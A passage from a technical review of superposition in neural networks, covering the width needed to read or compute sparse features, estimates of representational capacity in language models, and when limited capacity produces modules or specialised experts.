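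Whether 0.15 is small depends on what the reading is for. If a later layer only has to detect which features are active, it might use a cutoff of 1/2, which is 3.3 standard deviations above zero. An inactive feature exceeds this cutoff about once in 2,000 readings. But there are more than 65,000 inactive features, so about 30 of them would look active on a typical input, in addition to the 100 that are active.

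The error is much worse as a share of variance. A feature that is active on 100 in every 65,536 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.04, so noise of 0.15 is almost four times as large. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and equally variable, even the best linear readout explains on average only m/d of their variance, which is 1/16 here. This generalises the limit of one half for two features in one dimension, and greater sparsity does not increase the share explained. A layer can therefore score well at identifying active features and very poorly at reconstructing their values.

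### What different readouts need

Garg and colleagues ask for a strong guarantee. A single linear map must read every feature with an error below ε, for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. One way to achieve this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that even k aligned errors add up to less than ε. Using μ = ε/k in the packing argument gives a sufficient width of

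m = 4k² ln d / ε².

With ε = 1/2 and 65,536 features, a layer of 4,096 dimensions meets this condition for at most four active features. For 100 active features, the formula requires about 1.8 million dimensions, although 65,536 would be enough to give every feature its own dimension. The construction saves space only when k is very small compared with d.

Better arrangements cannot avoid most of this width requirement. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readout meeting their criterion needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(d/k). Their proof uses a d × d matrix of how strongly the reading of each feature responds to every feature. Its rank is at most m, because all the information passes through the layer's m dimensions. By Alon's theorem, a low-rank matrix with diagonal entries near 1 must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. If the layer is too narrow, this applies to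 every subset of about d/4k features, so each such subset contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A result from graph theory then shows that some feature belongs to at least 2k of these pairs. At least k of the unwanted responses in its reading have the same sign, so activating the k features that cause them produces an error above ε.

The proof requires d to be greater than 5k³/ε². For 100 active features and ε = 1/2, that means more than 20 million features, so the lower bound does not cover the example with 65,536 features.

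The proof depends on how much a feature's readout direction overlaps with the directions of other features. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions point almost the same way, but one linear map can still read every feature because the readout directions are nearly perpendicular to the component those directions share.

Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the linear map does not remove the near-k² requirement for on/off features. The opposite pair described earlier is not an exception, because the guarantee here covers every allowed input and the pair's readout fails when both features are active.

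Requiring success only on typical inputs makes a large difference. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one combination of active features, draws the feature directions at random, and finds the width at which all readings are probably accurate. Without noise, a width of

m = 2k ln(2d/δ) / ε²

keeps the probability of any error above ε below δ. The dependence on k is now linear because random errors add up in proportion to √k, so unlucky alignments of many overlaps are rare. For 100 active features out of 65,536, with ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 13,000 dimensions.

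Vompa's bound is conservative. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, work out more precisely when a linear readout with a well-chosen cutoff identifies every active feature. For random directions and random combinations of on/off features, the required width is about

m = k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

Here λ₁ is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds once in k draws on average, and λ₀ is the level it exceeds once in d − k draws. In the running example they are about 2.3 and 4.2, which gives a width of about 4,200. The best cutoff is about 0.64 instead of 1/2 because inactive features far outnumber active ones, so there are more chances to mistake an inactive feature for an active one than to miss an active one. At this width, a typical input still produces about one error of each kind. A somewhat wider layer makes errors unlikely.

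Sparse optimisation needs even less width. This readout finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that exactly reproduce the observed activation vector. Results from compressed sensing show that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features this way. The feature directions must satisfy restricted isometry, meaning the encoding roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Suitable random directions do so with high probability. The readout also needs all the feature directions and must solve a new optimisation problem for each input.

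The table applies these results to a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features. The last column uses formulas that assume random directions and no noise, so it is a rough comparison and not an estimate for any trained model.

| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Width needed | Active features at m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, error below 1/2 | Every combination | Between order (k²/log k) log(d/k) and order k² log d | 4 guaranteed |
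| Linear map with the best cutoff | Most random combinations | About k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | Just under 100 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | Order k log(d/k) | Depends on an unspecified constant |
| Sparse optimisation, nonnegative values | Most random combinations | About 2k ln(d/k) | About 400 |

The linear map with a cutoff most closely matches what a neuron in the next layer can do in one step. Several layers together might do something more like sparse optimisation. Real features also do not occur in random combinations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and could usefully have similar directions. A model that relied on this might handle "Christmas in July" poorly.

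### Estimates for language models

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions are available in dozens of open language models. The estimate requires a limit on how much directions can overlap in each model. Guha sets this limit at two standard deviations above the mean cosine similarity between all pairs of the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the entries in its vocabulary.

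To turn this figure into a count, Guha generated sets of up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions and used gradient descent to push them apart. The best simple fit to the results was

number of directions = m exp(mε²/1.293),

where ε is the largest overlap between any two vectors. A version with more parameters fitted slightly better, and Guha used it for these estimates:

| Model | Width | Tolerated overlap | Estimated directions |
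|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 460,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 | 15 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million. Guha regards Llama 2 70B as an outlier, but the formula is just as sensitive without it. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerated overlap, ε, from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the count from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore considers the absolute numbers unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. But comparisons are also unreliable, because a small change in ε can outweigh a doubling of the width. The larger counts are also extrapolated far beyond the 32,000 vectors in the experiments.

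Guha also uses the mean overlap plus two standard deviations to measure the tolerance, but the formula needs the largest overlap between any two directions, and some pairs exceed Guha's figure. For this reason, Guha's comparison with random vectors does not show that training packs directions much more tightly than chance, as the paper concludes it does. The comparison relies on a formula for random vectors that allows only 277 directions in Llama 2 7B, far fewer than its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions have overlaps with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64, so on Guha's measure their tolerance is 0.031, well below the model's 0.0645, however many directions there are.

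Even an accurate count of directions could not show whether a model is short of room, because that depends on how many features would be useful to the model, and nobody knows that number. Forty million directions would be ample for a model with a million useful features but too few for one with a billion. The count also leaves out how many features are active at the same time, which was decisive in the readout calculations. Guha similarly distinguishes the directions that could exist from those a model has learned to use.

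Because the tolerance comes from the trained model, the estimate could be too low for a model with few features to store. Such a model could keep its features far apart, and the small measured overlap would then produce a low estimated capacity. Guha finds that wider models tend to have smaller overlaps, but leaves open whether they need more reliable readings, have run out of useful features to add, or differ for some other reason related to size.

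### Storing answers and computing them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. One example is the AND of two on/off features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. If only a few of a million ANDs are ever 1 at once, a layer can store them all in a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of a million. Computing them may take far more resources, because the network's weights must specify which ANDs to compute.

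Adler and Shavit (2024) made this precise in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, as Shi and colleagues report. They considered a single network design that must be able to produce a list of n ANDs in any order, with its weights determining the order. Each of the n! possible orders needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(n!) bits, which is about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. With eight bits per weight, a single square matrix would need a width of at least 1,520 to hold that much information, and a matrix of that width might still be unable to do the computation.

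The width of a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight must therefore grow at least as fast as √(n log n). Adler and Shavit showed that this bound holds even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of a specified set of test inputs. They also constructed networks that are only slightly wider, of order √n log n, for inputs with at most two active features. The construction requires much larger networks as k grows.

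Their lower bound applies to designs that can produce any list in the family, and a network for one particular function may be much smaller. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, with a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of d features. According to Shi and colleagues, each of its ReLU neurons adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is positive only when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons connected to two particular features gives an estimate of their AND. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons, but when features are sparse this happens rarely enough for the average to be accurate.

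If the features arrive in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √d for a fixed k and a fixed error. This is fewer than Adler and Shavit's bound would give for the same number of ANDs, but the two results are consistent because "all pairs" is one fixed list. The result also concerns very large d. If each input feature has its own coordinate, the width grows only as the eighth power of log d, but for a million features (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the formula is of little use for networks of realistic size.

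Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random MLP layers make every pairwise AND readable with a linear map. So even if a probe can read an AND from a trained model's activations, the model may never have learned to compute it, and later layers may not use it.

### How much width pairwise ANDs need

Li and colleagues ask how wide a vector must be for a single layer of threshold units to compute every pairwise AND from it. The feature directions and the k active features are chosen at random. For each pair, a unit adds the readings of the two features. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the unit needs a cutoff between 1 and 2.

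The required width depends on the cutoff and on which errors matter. When d is so much larger than k that ln k is negligible beside ln d, and the cutoff is 3/2, a width of about 8k ln d makes every answer correct with high probability. Making the expected number of errors vanish requires twice that width, about 16k ln d. With the best cutoffs, these widths fall to 2k ln d and 4k ln d. The best cutoffs are higher than 3/2 because many more pairs have one active feature than two, which creates more chances for a false positive.

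The two error criteria differ because many ANDs share the same readings. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading, its ANDs with many active features can fail together. Most inputs then produce no errors, but a few produce an enormous number. In an extreme simulation with k = 1,024 and d = 1,024⁶⁴, all 4,096 random trials were error-free, but the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

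Computing ANDs directly takes more width than identifying the active features. The sum of the two lowest active readings must exceed the sum of the highest active reading and the highest inactive one, which raises the required width from k(λ₁ + λ₀)² to k(3λ₁ + λ₀)². For 100 active features out of 65,536, the required width rises from about 4,200 to about 12,400. The gap closes as d becomes much larger relative to k. If the layer must be correct for every combination of active features, the width grows as k² log d, much like the worst case for reading features.

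These figures count only the width of the stored vector. Each AND also has its own threshold unit, so 65,536 features require more than two billion units. The next layer would also have to store 4,950 active ANDs for every 100 active features. A practical network would have to compute a much smaller selection of ANDs.

### The compressed-computation dispute

The constructions by Adler, Shavit, Hänni and their colleagues show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Three studies with the same senior author have investigated whether it does, all using the same small task. Shi and colleagues review all three.

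Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons on 100 sparse features that could be positive or negative. For each feature fᵢ, the network had to output ReLU(fᵢ). The features entered and left through a fixed random embedding, and a residual connection carried the input past the hidden layer. A simple solution would compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than that solution would, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

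Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found another explanation for the lower loss. The directions in the random embedding overlap slightly, so the residual connection mixes a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. They showed that training the network is mathematically equivalent to training a plain one-layer MLP to produce

y = ReLU(f) + Mf,

where M is a matrix describing the overlaps. The term Mf is linear, and a network can improve its loss by fitting part of it without computing any additional ReLUs.

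When they set the mixing term M to zero, the advantage over the simple solution disappeared, even when they started from a network trained with M and continued training without it. Across mixing strengths from 0 to 0.08, the advantage was greatest near 0.03. The trained weights lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M. These results are good evidence that the mixing term caused the advantage, although the curves come from single training runs and the full mechanism remains unexplained. A solution they built by hand to exploit the mixing showed the same general pattern but did not match the trained network's loss.

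Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and then varied the loss function. With squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. When they instead raised errors to a power between 2.5 and 8, the network spread the error almost evenly over all the features, and the result hardly varied between ten random initialisations.

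The exponent in the loss could matter because higher powers penalise large errors more heavily, which favours spreading error across features over dropping some of them. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of e on both. With squared error, the second option has a lower loss only if 2e² is less than 1, so e must be below about 0.71. With the fourth power, 2e⁴ must be less than 1, so e can be as large as about 0.84.

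The network trained with the fourth power had learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. To test this explanation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons used by another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. They also replaced the trained weights with an approximation described by three numbers, and the loss rose by no more than 13%. The code involved all 100 functions but was imperfect, with outputs averaging about 81% of their correct slope.

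In one small task, a network with 50 neurons was trained to compute 100 functions. It dropped half of them under one loss and shared its neurons among functions under another, so the shortage of neurons did not by itself determine which structure appeared. Training can therefore find a way to compute more functions than there are neurons, though the original experiment did not demonstrate this. The result comes from a single task, and language models train on next-word prediction, which uses neither of these losses.

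## When does limited capacity produce separate subspaces or modules?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that features occur independently, so all pairs of equally frequent features were equally likely to be active together. Real features are often correlated. Fur and ears tend to appear in the same image, while a sentence is rarely in both French and German. Interference between two features raises the loss mainly when both are active, so a network that is short of dimensions can lower its loss by giving perpendicular directions to features that often occur together and letting those that rarely do overlap.

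### Two groups of features in a plane

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store four features, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. The two a features are both active with probability p and both inactive otherwise. The same is true of the two b features, independently of the a features. Each active feature takes an independent random value between 0 and 1.

One arrangement gives a₁ and a₂ perpendicular directions and puts b₁ opposite a₁ and b₂ opposite a₂. Features then interfere only when both groups are active, which happens with probability p². On the first axis, the layer stores a₁ − b₁. A plain ReLU readout underestimates the larger value by the smaller one and returns 0 for the smaller one. The total squared error on that axis is therefore twice the square of the smaller value, and it averages 1/3 when both groups are active. Over both axes, the expected error is 2p²/3.

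If the network instead puts a₁ opposite a₂ and b₁ opposite b₂, the same error of 1/3 occurs every time a group is active, so the total expected error is 2p/3. The network could also merge each pair, storing only a₁ + a₂ on one axis and b₁ + b₂ on the other. Reading each feature as half of its pair's sum then gives a total expected error of p/6.

| Arrangement | Expected total error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.4 |
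|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular within groups, opposite across groups | 2p²/3 | 0.0017 | 0.107 |
| Opposite within groups, perpendicular across groups | 2p/3 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| Each group merged into one direction | p/6 | 0.0083 | 0.067 |
| One group dropped, read as its mean | 2p/3 − p²/2 | 0.032 | 0.187 |

When p = 0.05, overlap within groups adds 20 times as much loss as overlap across them, and slightly more than dropping a whole group does. Merging does better than the first arrangement once p exceeds 1/4, because the two groups then often interfere with each other.

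In the first arrangement, both groups spread over the whole plane, so neither has its own subspace. Separate subspaces appear when only one feature in each group can occur at a time. Suppose a₁ and a₂ never occur together, and neither do b₁ and b₂, but an a feature often occurs with a b feature. Four features then fit in two dimensions without error if each group has its own axis, with a₁ opposite a₂ on one and b₁ opposite b₂ on the other.

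The same reasoning applies to whole tasks. Computations that a network performs at the same time interfere if they use the same directions, so a shortage of dimensions is a reason to separate them. It is also a reason to overlap computations that the network performs on different inputs, because these can share directions with little interference as long as later layers can detect which one is running.

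### Correlated features in trained toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on features grouped into sets. The features in a correlated set were either all zero or all nonzero, with independent values, while at most one feature in an anticorrelated set was active at a time. Training on two correlated pairs in two dimensions made the members of each pair perpendicular, whereas training on two anticorrelated pairs put the members of each pair opposite each other. Both results match the lowest-error arrangements described above for rare features.

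The pattern was similar in a larger model with two correlated sets of ten features and only ten dimensions. The ten directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so each set nearly formed an orthogonal basis for the layer, and the overlap was between directions from different sets. On inputs where only one set is active, the layer behaves almost as if it had no superposition, and methods that assume perpendicular features could work there. Elhage and colleagues caution against using such a local basis to infer the layer's behaviour on the full range of inputs.

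When three correlated pairs had to fit in two dimensions, training often arranged the six directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. According to Elhage and colleagues, six independent features would not form a hexagon in this model. The difference makes sense because neighbouring directions overlap positively, so when one feature is active, the reading of the other rises slightly. If the two always occur together, that reading should be positive anyway, whereas a negative overlap would push it towards zero.

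The hexagon survived only when features were very rare. As the researchers made them more frequent, pairs began to merge into single directions:

| Probability that a feature is active | Result for three correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | No pair merged |
| About 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| About 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| About 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
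| Above about 0.5 | Close to principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. For a correlated pair a and b, the first direction is (a + b)/√2. A network with room for only one direction stores that combination and drops (a − b)/√2. It can then recover roughly how active the pair is but cannot distinguish a from b.

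These experiments kept the width at two dimensions and increased the demand on it, first by adding features and then by making them more frequent. As room became scarcer, correlated features went from perpendicular to adjacent to merged. With ample room, every feature could have been perpendicular to every other. A moderate shortage removes the separation between features that rarely occur together, which makes the remaining separation within correlated sets noticeable, and a severe shortage removes that separation too.

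A network can also pass through some of these arrangements during training. One model, trained to represent two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, first learned a solution like PCA and later moved the features apart. Its six feature directions ended up pointing to the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. If training stops early, a network might therefore merge features that it had room to separate.

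### How many directions does each task receive?

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a sequence of artificial tasks, a setting where networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Each task had its own set of features. A fixed random network turned the features into input signals, which the classifier compressed into a layer with fewer dimensions than a single task had features. During each new task, they also replayed a sample of earlier data.

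To count the directions a task used, they activated each of its features alone, recorded the layer's response and collected the responses in a matrix. They then calculated the matrix's effective rank from its singular values, which measure how strongly the responses extend in each perpendicular direction. If σᵢ is the i-th singular value and pᵢ is its share of their total, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

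Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. Two singular values in a 9:1 ratio give an effective rank of about 1.4, because the responses lie mostly along one direction.

Effective rank was higher for tasks with sparser features, even though those features also overlapped more. Both can happen when the layer represents more features, since the additional features may spread over more directions and still overlap. Effective rank dipped slightly when a new task began and then recovered.

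Effective rank measures how many directions a task uses but not whether another task uses the same ones. In a layer with five dimensions, two tasks could each have an effective rank close to 5, and their responses would have to overlap almost completely. Wasilewski and colleagues found similar ranks for tasks the network had already been trained on and tasks it had not, which makes it doubtful that the measure reflects directions set aside for a task during training. It may largely describe how the layer responds to any set of features of a given sparsity.

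The researchers imposed the capacity shortage and varied the sparsity. They repeated the experiments with layers of nine and five dimensions and reported the same general patterns, but they did not measure whether tasks moved apart or together as the layer narrowed. Features lost the most strength when they were weakly represented and overlapped heavily with others, while strongly represented ones were fairly stable even with heavy overlap, so overlap alone did not determine forgetting. The researchers fitted equations to these changes. The selected terms varied between runs, but the signs of the main effects were stable.

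### Modules with few neurons or few connections

Researchers have found more direct evidence by varying networks' resources. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a recurrent network (one that updates its activations over several time steps) from two modules of 100 neurons each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to return the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. A module that identified its own digit therefore needed only one bit of information about the other digit, whether it was odd or even, to determine which of the two to return.

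Neurons within a module were fully connected. Between the modules, the number of connections in each direction ranged from all 10,000 possible ones down to a single one. Béna and Goodman scored the specialisation of a module as

(own − other) / (own + other),

where "own" and "other" measure how strongly the module is associated with its own digit and with the other module's digit. One version used the accuracy with which a retrained readout could identify each digit through a bottleneck of five neurons. Another measured how stable the module's activity was when one digit stayed fixed and the other changed. A third searched for a small set of weights that could identify a given digit, and counted how many of them lay in each module.

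The first two measures began to rise only when the modules had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them, or 100 in each direction. The third rose more gradually but stayed low until the share fell below about 11%. The wiring already looks very modular at 11%, where Q, a standard index of modular wiring, is 0.4. For this design, Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they are disconnected. Modular wiring is therefore poor evidence that the modules have different functions.

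In a larger follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) varied the number of neurons per module, the number of connections between modules and the correlation between the digits. Specialisation generally increased as neurons or connections became scarcer, though how much depended on the architecture. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most. This is partly a result of the design, because those connections are a module's only source of information about the other digit.

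The version in which both modules saw both digits is a better test of whether limited capacity makes modules specialise. Module size mattered most in that version, and the modules specialised when each was too small to identify both digits. The effect was weaker than with separate inputs, but nothing in the input assigned a particular digit to either module. The modules did not specialise when the digits were strongly correlated, because one digit gave a lot of information about the other. Elhage and colleagues' networks likewise merged correlated features when capacity was limited.

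The output design also affected specialisation. When the modules competed to give the answer, one module often ended up producing most of the answers, so it had to identify both digits. A shared readout led to more specialisation and reduced the need for an extreme shortage. Specialisation also varied over time within a single input, dropping sharply as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information. A single measurement at the end of processing can therefore miss specialisation that existed a few steps earlier.

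These experiments varied capacity directly, and separation grew as capacity shrank, as a capacity explanation predicts. However, the number of modules was fixed in advance, and the task already had two separable parts. The experiments therefore show that limited capacity can lead existing modules to divide a separable task between them, but they do not show that it would create modules in a uniform network.

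### Clusters and competition

Groups of specialised units can form without built-in modules. Neuroscientists trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 cognitive tasks, such as remembering a stimulus or choosing between two noisy ones, and found about 15 clusters, each made up of units that were active in the same tasks. Disabling a cluster mainly harmed performance on particular families of tasks. Most clusters served processes shared by several tasks. A later study of such networks, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, also found that different tasks reuse the same patterns of computation.

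In the clustering study, researchers trained 256 networks with different settings to see what produced the clusters. The networks that learned all the tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters, and the activation function affected the number most. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it had over five clusters, while about 80% of those whose activations level off at high values had only two. The researchers reported that their main results held for other network sizes, but they did not vary size in this comparison, so it offers little evidence that a shortage of units caused the clusters.

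More recently, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) encouraged modules through the training objective. It divided 512-neuron layers of an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest total activity passed on its output. One extra loss term rewarded a clear choice of module for each image, and another rewarded balanced use of modules across images. Neither term used the image labels, but images from related classes tended to go to the same module, about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

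In one version, the modules competed for a fixed total number of neurons, so one module could grow only if others shrank. This version linked modules more closely to image classes than equal fixed widths did, with little change in accuracy. But both versions used the same routing losses and the same total number of neurons. Under those losses, specialisation also appeared when all modules stayed active during training, although the modules then depended on each other and worked poorly alone. The experiment therefore shows that competition can organise modules, but not whether a narrower layer would increase specialisation.

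### Task subspaces in transformers

Recent studies of transformers have found subspaces associated with tasks, though the studies were not designed to test the effects of capacity. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each sequence came from rolling a biased six-sided die, and the model had to predict the next roll without being told which die was used.

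For dice seen in training, the model's internal state was roughly a weighted average of learned vectors, one for each die, plus components shared by all dice or tied to the latest roll. The weights closely matched the probability of each die given the rolls so far. For new dice, the model used statistics such as how often each number had come up, and represented them in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one for known dice. This second subspace appeared only when the training data included enough different dice.

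Yan and colleagues explain part of this with a theorem about dimensions. Five numbers are enough to describe the probabilities of a six-sided die, because all six must add up to 1. If the model has learned only three dice, the differences between their vectors span at most a plane, and positions in a plane cannot smoothly and accurately represent five independent numbers. The theorem shows that a model must use directions outside the subspace of known tasks when good predictions need many more dimensions than that subspace has, but not that these directions must be perpendicular to it. With many training dice, the known vectors may already span five dimensions, so the theorem then gives little reason to expect a second subspace.

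The model in the dice experiment had 128 dimensions throughout, many more than are needed to describe a die. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.09, so a nearly right angle between the subspaces is weak evidence that training separated them to avoid interference. Increasing the number of training dice might have made them harder to memorise, but it also made training favour a general method more strongly. Changing the width while keeping the dice the same would help separate these explanations.

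*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a pretrained language model infers a task from examples in its prompt. On tasks about factual relations, a low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream recovered most of the performance lost when the examples were corrupted. Other subspaces with the same number of dimensions had little effect, which is good evidence that the specific directions matter for the tasks. But a task that can be described with a few numbers could use a small subspace in a model of any width, so the result does not show that the model was short of capacity.

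### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains several groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that chooses a few experts for each input. This design builds in some of the separation that a dense model, which uses all its neurons for every input, would have to learn.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models should have less superposition. A dense layer computes every neuron, even when most are inactive, so sharing a neuron among rare features makes better use of that computation. If a model had to compute only its active neurons, it could replace each shared neuron with several dedicated ones and avoid the interference with almost no extra computation. MoE models partly meet this condition because they skip the neurons in unused experts.

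*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction in a version of the toy model. The dense model compressed 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions. The three MoE models also had 20 dimensions in total, split into four experts with five dimensions each (one active per input), ten experts with two each (two active), and twenty experts with one each (five active). Each input could therefore use only four or five dimensions in an MoE model, compared with 20 in the dense model.

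They estimated the number of represented features per dimension from the squared lengths of the feature directions, weighting each expert by how often the router used it. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. This supports the 2022 prediction. However, the measure describes crowding inside the experts, not how many different features the whole model stores.

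The dense model also had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In this comparison, less superposition came with less accurate reconstruction, whereas the paper's abstract suggests that MoE models may be easier to interpret without performing worse.

In the mixture-of-experts model, limiting each input to fewer dimensions reduced superposition, because the router could send inputs with different features to different experts. Features stored in different experts cannot interfere when only one of those experts is active. In a dense model, narrowing the layer would force all the features to share fewer dimensions, which usually increases overlap.

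Chaudhari and colleagues also compared models with the same number of dimensions active per input. With two features and one active dimension, the dense model dropped the less important feature when features were frequent, while an MoE model kept more of it in another expert. The abrupt boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension mostly gave way to gradual transitions. Adding experts also increased the total number of dimensions, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of routing from that of extra capacity.

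The experts did not always specialise. The researchers trained 100 models from a standard random initialisation, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature separately from the others and 387 represented exactly one. When that feature was the only one in an input, the router sent the input to the corresponding expert 67% of the time on average. When each expert's initial routing weights favoured its own set of features, the number of experts with no separate feature fell to 335. The router then always sent inputs containing only a separately represented feature to the expert that represented it. The models had the same capacity in both cases, so the division of features among experts depended partly on initialisation.

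## What produces the same structure when capacity is ample?

Initialisation can affect how experts divide up features, and it can also leave two unrelated features on one neuron in a network with neurons to spare. Correlations in the data, penalties on weights or activity, and the requirements of later layers can also make features overlap or keep them apart. Most of these mechanisms work even when every feature could have its own dimension, so they are alternative explanations for any structure attributed to a capacity shortage.

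### Collisions at initialisation

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Before training, each neuron has small random weights for all the features. If training then favours storing each feature in a single neuron, the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature usually ends up representing it. Sometimes one neuron starts with the largest weight for two unrelated features, so it can end up representing both.

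A preliminary report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates the effect in a version of the toy model with no biases. Each training input contains exactly one active feature, with value 1. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, pushes the hidden neurons towards zero. The total loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

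The first term makes each entry of wᵢ grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero entries at the same rate. Leaving out interference and a constant factor, an entry of size x changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)x − λ.

Entries of wᵢ larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the length of wᵢ approaches 1, this threshold rises and more entries shrink to zero, until only one neuron still represents the feature.

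The number of collisions follows from counting pairs. Two given features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

d(d − 1)/(2m) ≈ d²/(2m).

With 100 features, that is about 25 collisions in a layer of 200 neurons and about 0.5 in a layer of 10,000.

Only about half of these collisions produce a polysemantic neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the weights have opposite signs, the inner product of the two directions is negative and the output ReLU sets the unwanted output to zero, so the features can share the neuron without interfering. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about d²/(4m), or 12 in the layer of 200 neurons.

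With 256 features, this formula predicts that the number of polysemantic neurons falls from 64 to four as the total number of neurons rises from 256 to 4,096. Experiments over this range showed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The predicted count is only approximate when m is close to d, because a neuron can then attract three or more features.

Doubling the width m halves the number of collisions, but they become rare only when m is around d². So even if mixing fades as a network widens, a shortage of dimensions may not have caused it. The width at which mixing fades is more informative, because a shortage ends once m reaches d.

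The geometry also doesn't show whether limited capacity caused the structure, because two features that share a neuron with opposite signs form the same opposite pair that toy models learn when they have too few dimensions.

### How far chance can explain real networks

The experiment's result depends heavily on its data. No input contains two active features, so sharing a neuron never causes an error. The on/off features in the earlier calculation can occur together, so an opposite pair has an expected error of 2p², which separate neurons would avoid. At p = 0.01, this error is only 0.0002, so training might take a long time to remove it. In a comment on the preliminary report, one reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough. The researchers agreed that the result was sensitive to the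 assumption that features never occur together, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do.

The L1 penalty is another limitation, since few networks are trained with one. Without it, this model has no privileged basis, so nothing pushes features to align with individual neurons. The published paper also obtained incidental polysemanticity from noise in the neurons, which makes the result less dependent on one unusual penalty. Bereska and Gavves explain that noise can also mix features by encouraging redundancy. Their example is dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons. A network can protect a feature against dropout by storing it in several neurons. If 100 features each use four of 200 neurons, the average neuron serves two features, even though there are twice as many neurons as features.

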